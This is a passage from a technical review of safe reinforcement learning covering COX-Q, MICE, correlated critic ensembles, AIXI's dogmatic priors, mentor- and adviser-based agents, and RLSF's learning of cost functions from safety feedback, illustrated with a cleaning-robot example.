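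Suppose a car can accelerate or steer towards a free lane. One unit of acceleration adds 3 to the reward and 2 to the cost, while one unit of steering adds 1 to the reward and removes 1 from the cost. With λ = 0.5, the combined direction is 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 units of acceleration and 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 units of steering. Cost would rise by 2 × 2 − 1.5 = 2.5. To prevent this, COX-Q subtracts a multiple of the cost direction (2, −1). The multiple is 2.5 divided by the squared length of that direction, 2² + 1² = 5, which gives 0.5. The result is 1 unit of acceleration and 2 of steering. The cost now stays the same and the reward rises by 5, so the car still makes progress but steers more and accelerates less. (The example assumes equal random noise in both actions. If the noise differs, COX-Q takes this into account.)

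### How far to go

The second rule uses the mean cost estimate instead of the optimistic one. Let r be the limit minus the mean predicted cost, s the rate at which that prediction rises along the chosen direction, and η the longest permitted step. If r is not negative and s is positive, the step length is

η* = min(η, r/s).

With a limit of 5 and a mean prediction of 4.4, r is 0.6. If the prediction rises by 0.2 per unit of step length, a full step of 6 would take it to 5.6, so COX-Q shortens the step to 0.6/0.2 = 3, where the prediction is 5. If the prediction falls along the chosen direction, the agent takes the full step, even if the prediction already exceeds the limit. If it exceeds the limit and would rise further, the step length is zero. COX-Q also lowers η when the average cost of recent steps exceeds the limit and raises it when that average is below the limit.

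The step rule brings back some of the avoidance that optimism was supposed to remove. In the earlier corridor example, the optimistic cost estimate was 18, the mean was 28 and the limit was 25. The optimistic estimate is under the limit, but because the mean is over it, COX-Q shortens or cancels a shift towards the corridor, and the robot can enter only through the policy's ordinary random noise. If the mean is too high, the rule helps keep it that way by limiting the visits that could correct it.

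### Five critics with one set of targets

COX-Q uses five cost critics, each of which predicts 25 quantiles of the future cost in the driving tests. For training, it pools and sorts all five critics' predictions and can discard some of the lowest, which counteracts underestimates. If one critic predicts 0, 4 and 8 and another predicts 1, 5 and 12, the pooled average is 5, or 6 without the lowest value. For reward, COX-Q discards the highest predictions instead. Critics trained this way are called truncated quantile critics. However, Li and colleagues truncated the cost predictions only in the running tasks, not in navigation or driving.

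As in ORAC, the uncertainty estimate is the spread of the critics' predictions for each quantile. In the example, it is 2 for the highest quantile and 0.5 for each of the other two.

All five critics learn from the same pooled targets, so their errors can become similar. Li and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because it may suppress disagreement between the critics about actions just outside the data. In the driving tests, the critics also share the body of one network and differ only in their final layers, which probably makes them even more alike.

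### Overtaking, intersections and junctions

SMARTS is a traffic simulator in which the surrounding cars react to the agent's car. Li and colleagues used three scenarios: overtaking a slow car on a two-lane highway, and turning left across traffic at an intersection and at a T-junction, both without traffic lights. The car earns reward for distance and a bonus of 30 for reaching its goal. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurs a cost of 10 and ends the episode. An episode also ends after 60 seconds, with no cost, so a car that just waits complies with any cost limit.

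Each method trained for 512,000 steps and then drove 2,000 test runs per scenario. The table compares COX-Q with an ORAC-style explorer and with CAL, an earlier method that uses cautious cost estimates without optimistic exploration. The last column counts collisions and road departures during training.

| Scenario | Method | Collisions | Off-road | Timeouts | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
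| Overtaking | ORAC-style | 97 | 3 | 887 | 3,215 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 99 | 4 | 0 | 1,665 |
| Overtaking | CAL | 186 | 7 | 1 | 1,544 |
| Intersection | ORAC-style | 18 | 1 | 12 | 3,589 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 12 | 2 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Intersection | CAL | 23 | 1 | 1 | 739 |
| T-junction | ORAC-style | 28 | 5 | 86 | 3,837 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 21 | 0 | 5 | 1,794 |
| T-junction | CAL | 36 | 0 | 17 | 1,675 |

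In the overtaking scenario, the ORAC-style car was more hesitant than COX-Q. It timed out in 44 per cent of its runs, while COX-Q never did. It was also more dangerous in the runs that did not time out, colliding in 8.7 per cent of them, compared with 5.0 per cent for COX-Q. The total number of collisions was almost the same for both because the ORAC-style car had far fewer runs without a timeout.

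Li and colleagues credit the direction rule, which seeks both reward and lower cost. The ORAC-style car's many accidents in training may also have made it overestimate the cost of overtaking and settle for staying behind the slow car. The published results cannot confirm this because they do not compare predicted and true costs in the driving tests.

Each method had one training run per scenario, with the same random seed. The 2,000 test runs measure the resulting policy accurately, but another seed might have produced a car that overtakes or one that waits. In the guarded maze, runs of the same algorithm with different seeds ended on different routes. The timeouts in particular could reflect one unlucky training run. The differences in collisions at the intersection and T-junction are only about one standard error each, so they could be chance even for fixed policies. The training figures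 are more convincing, since the ORAC-style explorer had roughly two to three times as many unsafe events as COX-Q in all three scenarios. CAL had fewer than COX-Q, so optimistic exploration still led to more unsafe events under the new rules.

The comparison has other weaknesses. ORAC's code was not public, and Li and colleagues found no settings that made the original version stable in these tasks, so they rebuilt its exploration on their own critics. They also set a cost limit of 0.01, or about one accident in 1,000 episodes, so that the car would stay above the limit during training and reward and cost would conflict. COX-Q's best result, at the intersection, was seven accidents per 1,000 runs, so it also exceeded the limit. Because the car was nearly always above the limit, the tests provide little evidence about the gradual shortening of steps. Li and colleagues also turned off the automatic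 adjustment of η, because it would have reduced η to zero.

Li and colleagues tested the parts separately in simulated running tasks with ten seeds. ORAC-style and COX exploration both raised the training cost, but COX-Q kept it within the limit. The version with pooled critics and no optimistic exploration also earned more reward than the older methods, so most of the gain came from the critics.

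### Costs that look too low

The results differed in five navigation tasks, also run with ten seeds. The reward and cost directions conflicted in fewer than 10 per cent of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2 per cent in one task. COX exploration, ORAC-style exploration and no optimistic exploration performed about equally well. Most steps had zero cost, and the critics predicted too little cost early in training, so the agent exceeded the cost limit in both training and testing. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation is the main bottleneck in tasks with rare costs, ahead of the exploration method.

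This is evidence against treating overestimated cost as the usual problem. A critic makes errors in both directions, but a policy that seeks low cost tends to select actions whose cost is underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic independently predicts 8 or 12 for each with equal probability, so each prediction is right on average. The agent picks the action with the lower prediction, which is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 only if both predictions are too high. It therefore expects a cost of 9 on average but incurs 10. With ten such actions, it would almost always expect 8. Training the critic then spreads these low predictions to earlier steps.

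Gao and colleagues make this argument for policies that exceed the limit, because that is when an algorithm puts the most weight on reducing cost. Choosing the action with the lower estimated cost also leaves overestimates uncorrected, as in the corridor, so the same agent can make both errors.

### Remembering where costs occurred

To correct the underestimates, Gao and colleagues designed MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation). It stores states in which the agent incurred a cost and adds an artificial cost, c_I, to any state that resembles them:

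c_I = √(Σ ξ/(l² + ξ)).

The sum runs over the ten nearest stored states, l is the distance to each, and ξ is 0.001. If all ten are identical to the present state, c_I is √10 ≈ 3.2. If all ten are at a distance of 0.1, it is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. MICE then rescales these values for training. The critic learns from the real cost plus βc_I. MICE compares the critic's predictions with the costs along recent trips, then raises β if the predictions have been too low and lowers it if they have been too high. β also shrinks with every update, so the artificial cost eventually disappears.

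Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation and four running tasks, with six seeds, ten million steps and a cost limit of 25. MICE exceeded the limit much less than earlier methods, with similar or better reward. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its cost predictions started higher than the other methods' and approached the true values.

A simpler remedy, taking the larger of two critics' predictions, reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. Gao and colleagues explain that the two networks remain correlated and so tend to be wrong together. Adding a constant to every cost lowered reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. As with the conservative critics of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the effect of the extra cost depends on where it is added.

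MICE could make the cleaning robot's avoidance worse. Its memory holds only costly states, so a collision in the corridor raises the cost estimate for nearby states, no matter how many trips went well. MICE refills the memory with costly states from the latest policy, so the collision is no longer stored once the robot has stopped going there, but the critic still receives no new data about the corridor. Gao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true costs, but one of their conditions is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which an agent that avoids the corridor does not do.

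### Critics that agree and are wrong

Correlation between critics is a problem for every method that estimates uncertainty from their disagreement. Suppose the robot made all its trips through the corridor on weekday mornings, and each cost about 4. Five critics trained on these trips might predict 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 for a Saturday evening, when staff park trolleys there and the true cost is 20. The spread of these predictions is about 0.06, so even a pessimistic estimate with β = 2 is only 4.13. The opposite error is also possible. If the critics all learned from the same early collision and agree on 9 for a corridor whose true cost is 4.5, the optimistic estimate is also close to 9, and the robot stays out.

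Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain the problem with a standard decomposition:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the aleatoric part. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training run or data set to another, and bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions across them. The spread of an ensemble captures only part of the variance, usually the part due to random starting weights and the order of the data. It does not reflect an error that every member makes.

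They illustrate this with an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly on the left and changes slowly on the right. The data on the left have almost no noise, but only about 18 per cent of the samples fall there. An ensemble of neural networks smoothed over the oscillations and was systematically wrong on the left, yet its members largely agreed. The error was counted as noise, so the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too high and the epistemic one too low. The example is not about reinforcement learning, but a cost critic with the same fault would treat an unfamiliar corridor as a well-known one with highly variable costs. ORAC's margin lowers only the epistemic part, so it would not encourage the agent to explore the corridor further.

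Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of five networks on eight data sets. One task was to predict traffic speeds at points in a road network without measurements. The ensemble's uncertainty was low across the whole map, with occasional spikes at points that had data. A Gaussian process on the same roads became less certain further from the data, as it should. On a score that penalises confident errors, where lower is better, the ensemble got 2.39 and the Gaussian process 0.98. A baseline that predicted the same average and spread everywhere got 1.37, so the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were worse than a constant spread, although its speed predictions were better.

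The other data sets were less extreme, but the gain over a single network remained small. The gain did not improve with ten networks, or when the test data differed from the training data. Vieira and colleagues call this "epistemic collapse" and trace it partly to how graph networks average information from neighbouring points. Ordinary cost critics do not average in this way, so the result may not fully apply to them.

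Ensembles do better in other fields. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still treats them as the standard method. In *probly* (2026), they clearly outperformed a single network at recognising images very different from the training data. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) comes closer to an agent's situation, because it trained several methods on one region of fluid turbulence inputs and tested them outside it. The ensemble's uncertainty estimate was the second best, behind a Gaussian process, but it was overconfident at the border of the training data. This is a problem for a safe agent, because its next exploratory step usually starts there.

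Larger networks may not help. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that members of an ensemble tend to become more alike as they grow. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, advises designers to test whether the members disagree on unfamiliar inputs. A safe agent can run this test only where somebody has measured the true cost, which rules out the places it avoids.

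### Making the critics disagree

Li and colleagues suggest random priors as a remedy. Each critic's prediction is the sum of a trained network and a fixed network with random weights. Where there are data, the trained network learns to cancel the random one, so all critics make the same prediction. The random parts don't have to cancel where data are missing, and the predictions spread out. This spread flags unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't measure how wrong the critics are there, because its size depends on how large the designer made the random parts.

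*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another remedy, EDAC, which compares the directions in which each critic's prediction changes as the action changes, and penalises the critics when these directions are similar. This improved the uncertainty estimates when learning from stored data. It might suit COX-Q, whose exploration follows these same directions, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

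*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) picks points just outside the training data and penalises each ensemble member for agreeing there with a reference network trained on the normal data. The disagreement then extends to places further from the data. The designer still has to choose the points and the strength of the penalty, and too much forced disagreement would make a pessimistic agent avoid places where its critics predict accurately.

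### Avoiding the unfamiliar on purpose

Once an agent has finished learning, it has good reason to avoid unfamiliar situations, because trying them adds risk without improving its policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) used uncertainty estimates to help robots avoid such situations among fixed obstacles. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended the method to moving obstacles, such as pedestrians.

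Their agent considers several headings and speeds. For each, an ensemble predicts the probability of a collision, and the agent chooses the option with the lowest

λ_v × variance + λ_c × mean + λ_g × time to goal,

where the mean and variance are those of the predicted probabilities and the three λs are weights. Suppose a familiar heading has a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.01, an unfamiliar one has 0.12 and 0.04, and both take equally long. With λ_c = 10 and λ_v = 20, the familiar heading scores 1.2 and the unfamiliar one 2.0, so the agent takes the familiar one.

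In simulation, Lütjens and colleagues trained the agent without sensor faults and then added noise, hid the obstacle's position or speed, or dropped a fifth of the observations. The total variance rose from 0.36 in normal conditions to between 0.82 and 2.41. The cautious agent collided less often than an agent with λ_v = 0 in three of the four cases. With dropped observations, the two collided about equally often, but the agent with λ_v = 0 took longer to reach its goal.

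The ensemble missed one change in how the obstacles behaved. Its variance hardly rose when Lütjens and colleagues trained the agent among obstacles that made way for it and then tested it among obstacles that did not. They suggest that the new behaviour may have resembled the training data, since cooperative obstacles also move in straight lines when far away, or that the method was overconfident. In either case, the penalty did not lead the agent to keep a greater distance.

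The same caution can do harm during training. In one test, an obstacle stood close to the agent's starting point, directly between it and the goal. With a constant penalty on variance, the agent kept repeating a familiar but bad action and never learned to go round the obstacle, and 80 per cent of its runs ended in a collision. Lütjens and colleagues solved this by starting with a negative λ_v and raising it during training. With λ_v = −20, the two headings in the example score 0.8 and 0.4, and the agent tries the unfamiliar one. When the obstacle was further away, the agent learned to avoid it with either the constant or the rising penalty.

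A negative penalty is acceptable in a simulator, where a collision damages nothing. But the cleaning robot has to learn in a building where people work, and it keeps learning after it starts its job. If it treats every day as deployment, it will never find out about the corridor. Treating the first weeks as training would let it explore, but it would then need a limit on exploration from the first trip, when its cost critic is least able to enforce one.

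## Bayesian agents that never deviate, and agents that ask for help

Many of the failures so far came from poor estimates, such as an average based on one trip or five neural networks that shared an error. An ideal Bayesian agent has no such defects, but it can still avoid a good option forever. Such an agent assigns a probability to every world it considers possible, updates these probabilities correctly after each observation and works out the best plan exactly.

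The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives each one a prior weight, its probability before any data arrive, which is higher for environments with shorter programs. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all these environments. AIXI has no separate cost or cost limit, so harm affects its choices only by lowering reward.

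*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI needs no exploration bonus. It tries an unfamiliar action when the information is worth more than the reward it expects to lose, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

### A prior that punishes every deviation

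How well this works depends on the prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior", which puts a large weight on a world where any deviation from a particular policy brings zero reward forever.

Suppose the agent's present policy earns a reward of 0.5 per step and the agent considers two possible worlds. Deviating from the policy earns 1 per step from then on in the friendly world and 0 in the feared world. If the feared world has a prior weight of 0.6, deviating has an expected reward of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 per step, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stays with its policy.

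Staying gives the agent no information about which world is real. Both worlds give the same rewards along the present path, so the data so far have the same probability p in each. The updated weight of the feared world is 0.6p/(0.6p + 0.4p) = 0.6, and it will still be 0.6 after a million steps. Unlike the corridor robot, which had one bad trip, this agent has never had a bad experience.

It matters that the feared loss lasts for ever. Suppose instead that by deviating in the feared world the agent would lose only one step's reward, and could then go back to earning 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a constant 0.5 is worth 0.5, deviating once would be worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.67. This is more than 0.5, so the agent would deviate and find out which world it was in.

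The general theorem holds for any computable policy π, any weighted mixture ξ of all computable environments and any ε > 0. Leike and Hutter prove that there is another such mixture, ξ′, under which following π is the only optimal action as long as the agent has followed π so far and

V(π) > ε,

where V(π) is the reward that π can still expect under ξ, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent with this prior gives up π only when its prospects under π are very poor, because it then has little to lose.

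The prior ξ′ is a mixture of ξ, with weight ε/2, and a world ν, with weight ½. ν behaves exactly like ξ until the agent deviates from π, and then gives zero reward. While the agent follows π, the probability it assigns to ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), so a deviation is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. With ε = 0.1, the agent assigns ν a probability of about 91 per cent, and a deviation is worth at most about 0.09.

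π can be a very bad policy. For every computable policy, Leike and Hutter show that some prior makes AIXI earn almost exactly what that policy earns, in every environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to collections of environments that do not include the mixture itself, by giving every environment a twin that punishes deviation.

Leike and Hutter describe such a prior as an unlucky or adversarial choice. But AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and there is no agreed natural choice of language. For an agent that only predicts, a different language adds at most a fixed number of errors. AIXI has no such limit, because it learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never takes.

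Avoiding the deviation isn't a mistake in reasoning either. If 0.6 is the right weight, deviating would ruin six out of ten agents in this position.

### Giving up after a cheap failure

A Bayesian agent can also stop exploring under a fairly ordinary prior, with no threat of ruin. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which an agent has two actions. The first always earns 0.5. The second either earns 0 for ever, or earns 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent gives "0 for ever" a prior weight of ½ and each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, … a weight of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)). Its discount factor is 0.9.

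At step 0, the second action yields a reward with probability ¼. If it doesn't, the agent loses one step's reward and returns to the first action. Trying the second action once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, more than the 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore early.

Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and earns 0. This rules out all starting steps up to 100 and raises the probability that the action never yields a reward to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts yielding rewards at step 150, the agent misses half of the possible reward on every later step. By the same calculation, a failed try as early as step 9 would make it stop.

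### The price of trying everything

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal by its own calculation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws one world at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. In the example with the feared world, each draw has a 40 per cent chance of making the agent deviate, so it will almost certainly deviate within ten draws. It then earns 1 a step if the friendly world is real, and 0 for ever otherwise.

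Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent must take such gambles to be certain of eventually finding the best behaviour. They study strong asymptotic optimality, which requires that, in every computable environment, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best still available shrinks to zero with probability 1. This requirement is weak because it compares the agent only with what is possible from its present position. An agent in a trap meets it, since nothing better is available there.

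The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action leads to almost maximal reward for ever. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε.

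Cohen and colleagues apply this to the event that the agent is destroyed. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. (They note that the word doesn't fit a chess program, which never had that ability.)

The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every plan infinitely often, including any plan that could destroy it. Suppose the agent tries some plan only four times, although the opportunity keeps returning. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward for ever after the fifth try. In that environment, the best available value is 1 at every opportunity, while the agent's own value stays below 1 by a fixed margin, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal. If each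 try has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this is about 37 per cent after 1,000 tries and less than 0.005 per cent after 10,000.

This proof and the dogmatic prior both use a world that matches all the data until the agent does something new. The dogmatic agent gives so much weight to the possibility that the new action leads to disaster that it never takes that action. The asymptotically optimal agent can't rule out that one more try would lead to a heaven, so it has to keep trying.

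A similar theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time. It applies to the Thompson-sampling agent, which explores too thoroughly to escape destruction even where a heaven exists. Neither theorem gives a time for the destruction, which could come long after any real agent's working life. Both theorems are about agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. A designer who knows the agent can recover from every mistake can let it explore freely. Cohen and colleagues think their result makes AIXI's decision to stop exploring look reasonable.

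### One question to an adviser

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two small worlds to show why the agent needs outside knowledge. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state with zero reward forever. In the second, the actions' roles are swapped. The agent must make its first choice without data. If it chooses a with probability q, it ruins itself with probability 1 − q in the first world and q in the second, so every algorithm has at least a one-half chance of ruin in one of the two worlds.

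An adviser who knows which world the agent is in solves the problem at once. The agent lets the adviser choose the first action, and the adviser chooses action a. A competent adviser would never choose a in the second world, so the agent knows that it is in the first and needs no further help.

Kosoy's algorithm extends this to N hypotheses, each of which describes both the dynamics and the adviser's habits. The environment must have finitely many states and actions. The adviser must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that leads into a trap and, in every state, has a probability above some ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

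The agent draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and, for a fixed number of steps, follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the adviser would sometimes take that action in that state. Otherwise it lets the adviser choose. It also drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, because otherwise the slightest doubt would force it to delegate. This creates a small risk of dropping the true hypothesis.

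Each delegation gives the agent information about which hypothesis is true. Its initial uncertainty is limited, so it needs only a limited number of delegations. With a discount factor γ, the agent plans over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that the average reward lost per step is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent plans 16 times as far ahead, the bound on the average loss halves and the number of delegations doubles.

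The constants in Kosoy's bound are large. Suppose there are ten hypotheses, four actions and an adviser who takes the best action a tenth of the time. Even if the bound's unspecified constant were 1, the agent would have to plan over more than 30 million steps before the bound ruled out the worst possible result.

The agent can do much better than its adviser. If no action leads to a trap, an adviser who chooses at random still counts as sane. An agent that always delegated would earn no more than this adviser, but Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward.

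### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow environments that never return to the same state and an infinite number of hypotheses. Their agent collects world models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

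In the two-world example with β = 0.95, the agent includes both worlds, so its worst-case value for a deviation is 0. Without help, this agent would be more dogmatic than AIXI, because it would stay with its policy even if the feared world had a weight of only 0.06, when AIXI would value a deviation at 0.94.

A mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, does the exploring. At each step, the agent draws one world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the modeled mentor would get in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The agent also defers to the mentor if its worst-case value is zero whatever it does.

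Suppose the agent is sure the mentor would deviate, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. With probability 0.4, the agent draws the friendly world, where the mentor earns 1 and the agent's own policy earns 0.5. The margin is below this difference of 0.5 a quarter of the time, so the agent asks with probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 per step. If the mentor deviates and earns 1, the agent rules out the feared world and can then deviate by itself.

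Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and is simple enough for the agent's world models to detect. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior weight of a world that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward for ever. This is the same kind of feared world as in the dogmatic prior, but here it protects the agent. The data cannot count against it any more than against the true world until E happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes it into account. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. But if w is one in a million, a failure probability below 5 per cent requires a β above 0.99999995. Cohen and Hutter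 add that their agent is only practical to compute when the set of world models is very simple.

This agent can also outperform its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

However, the safety theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If the mentor never sends the cleaning robot through the corridor, entering it is unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably never enter it. The robot can choose better than its mentor among the things the mentor does, but it will rarely discover anything else. Kosoy's agent similarly depends on its adviser, because the guarantee requires an adviser who sometimes takes the best action.

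*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the same kind of pessimism to an agent that has to stay close to a learned copy of a trusted person's policy. A pessimistic copy keeps the agent from doing anything the person might never do, whereas an ordinary Bayesian copy rules out only what the agent knows the person would never do. When no action passes the stricter test, the agent can decline to act and ask for help.

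### When to ask

Cohen and colleagues also designed a less cautious agent, called Mentee, which explores only by deferring to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's next steps, the more likely it is to defer. Like Kosoy's agent, it has only a limited amount to learn, so it defers less often over time. In the long run, it does at least as well as its mentor. When it isn't deferring, it maximises expected reward, so it could still enter a trap that its world model fails to predict.

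The test of Mentee used a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 0.2 probability of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps and, on average over 20 runs, earned more than the mentor did. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Those agents had no access to the mentor's knowledge of the traps, so the test is better evidence of the value of that knowledge than of the value of Mentee's rule for asking.

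Later work gives a rate for the decline in questions. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) is expected to spend at most on the order of T^(2/3) log T of its first T steps exploring with mentors. The bound on the share of steps spent this way falls by a factor of about five as T goes from a thousand to a million.

In some settings an agent cannot safely ask for help less often. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat each step's payoff as the chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake, so the agent must maximise the product of all payoffs. They prove that in general any algorithm either constantly asks a mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting where catastrophes are impossible, both the rate of asking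 and how far the agent falls short of the mentor can approach zero.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its current state is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. This rule makes sense only if advice about one state also holds for similar states.

### Learning the cost function from an evaluator

A mentor has to be available while the agent is acting. It can be easier to find an evaluator, either a person or a program, that recognises unsafe behaviour afterwards. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses such an evaluator to learn the cost function. Its algorithm, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), is given the reward and the cost limit but not which steps have a cost.

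RLSF divides a trajectory into segments, and between rounds of training the evaluator labels a segment unsafe if at least one step in it was unsafe. Longer segments require fewer labels but make it harder to tell which steps were unsafe. One could multiply the estimated probabilities that each step is safe, but this product shrinks towards zero over long segments. For 500 steps that are each safe with a probability of 99 per cent, it is 0.7 per cent.

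RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the individual steps. With enough data, the classifier learns what share of each kind of step's occurrences are in safe segments. A step gets a cost of 1 if that share is below half, and 0 otherwise.

This method overestimates cost because it labels a safe step as unsafe whenever that step shares a segment with an unsafe one. It always labels unsafe steps correctly. Suppose the cleaning robot passes the copy room on ten trips, and six of them include a collision further on. If each trip is one segment, RLSF assigns the copy room a cost of 1, although no collision has ever happened there. In theory, any policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it, provided that the feedback covers every state. However, the robot may avoid the copy room unnecessarily.

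Chirra and colleagues saw this effect in the Car Circle task, where each label covered a whole episode. Raising the cost limit to compensate for the overestimate improved the agent's performance. But designers cannot know the size of the overestimate in advance, and they lose the safety guarantee if they raise the limit by more than the overestimate.

### Asking only about new trajectories

To save the evaluator's time, RLSF shows the evaluator only trajectories that contain at least a set number of new states. A hash function assigns similar states the same code, and a state is new if its code has not yet appeared in the feedback. The number of questions falls automatically as the agent encounters fewer new states. Unlike an ensemble, this method doesn't rely on several networks giving different outputs where data are scarce.

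In tests with three seeds, it generated about 1,950 questions on average. It worked better than choosing trajectories at random or choosing those the classifier was least certain about, both of which had a budget of 2,000 questions.

However, the rule can preserve an overestimate of cost. If the robot makes a faultless trip past the copy room and meets no new states, the evaluator never sees the trip, so the estimate stays too high. A new action in a familiar state doesn't prompt a question either. Chirra and colleagues tried including actions in the novelty test, but this made performance worse.

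RLSF was tested on 11 simulated tasks with six seeds each. The table compares it with PPO-Lagrangian, an on-policy algorithm that uses a multiplier λ and is given the true cost function. The comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage because its figures are averages, while those for PPO-Lagrangian come from its best run.

| Task | Safety measure | PPO-Lagrangian, true cost: return, safety | RLSF, learned cost: return, safety |
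|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | Unsafe steps | 45.26, 0.4% | 36.42, 1.9% |
| Car Circle | Unsafe steps | 14.34, 0.84% | 9.37, 0.54% |
| Walker2d | Unsafe steps | 2,947, 0.16% | 2,783, 0.05% |
| Point Goal | Cost (limit 40) | 26.16, 34.19 | 24.65, 35.08 |
| Car Goal | Cost (limit 40) | 27.37, 41.67 | 24.28, 41.25 |
| Point Push | Cost (limit 35) | 6.00, 26.08 | 2.68, 30.51 |

Chirra and colleagues report that RLSF came within about 80 per cent of PPO-Lagrangian's best run on seven of the 11 tasks. It was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian in three simulated driving scenarios: changing lanes, avoiding a blocked path and overtaking.

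A cost function learned on one robot can also be used to train another. Chirra and colleagues learned one while training a simple simulated robot called Point, then used it to train a four-legged robot on the same circle task. The return was 2.00, compared with 2.69 when training on the true cost, and 0.18 per cent of steps were unsafe, compared with 0.63 per cent. Overestimating the cost would produce this pattern, but the test had only three seeds.

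The savings in labelling are smaller on the harder tasks. In the driving, Goal and Push tasks, the evaluator labelled every step. The untrained cars drove so badly that almost any longer segment would have contained an unsafe step. *TraCeS* (2025) addresses this problem by learning, from labels for whole trajectories, how much each step contributed to a violation.

In the RLSF experiments, a script gave the labels instead of a person. It used the true cost function, so it never made a mistake. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback would be noisier. An evaluator sees a trajectory only after the agent has completed it, so unlike a mentor, it cannot keep the agent out of a trap the first time.
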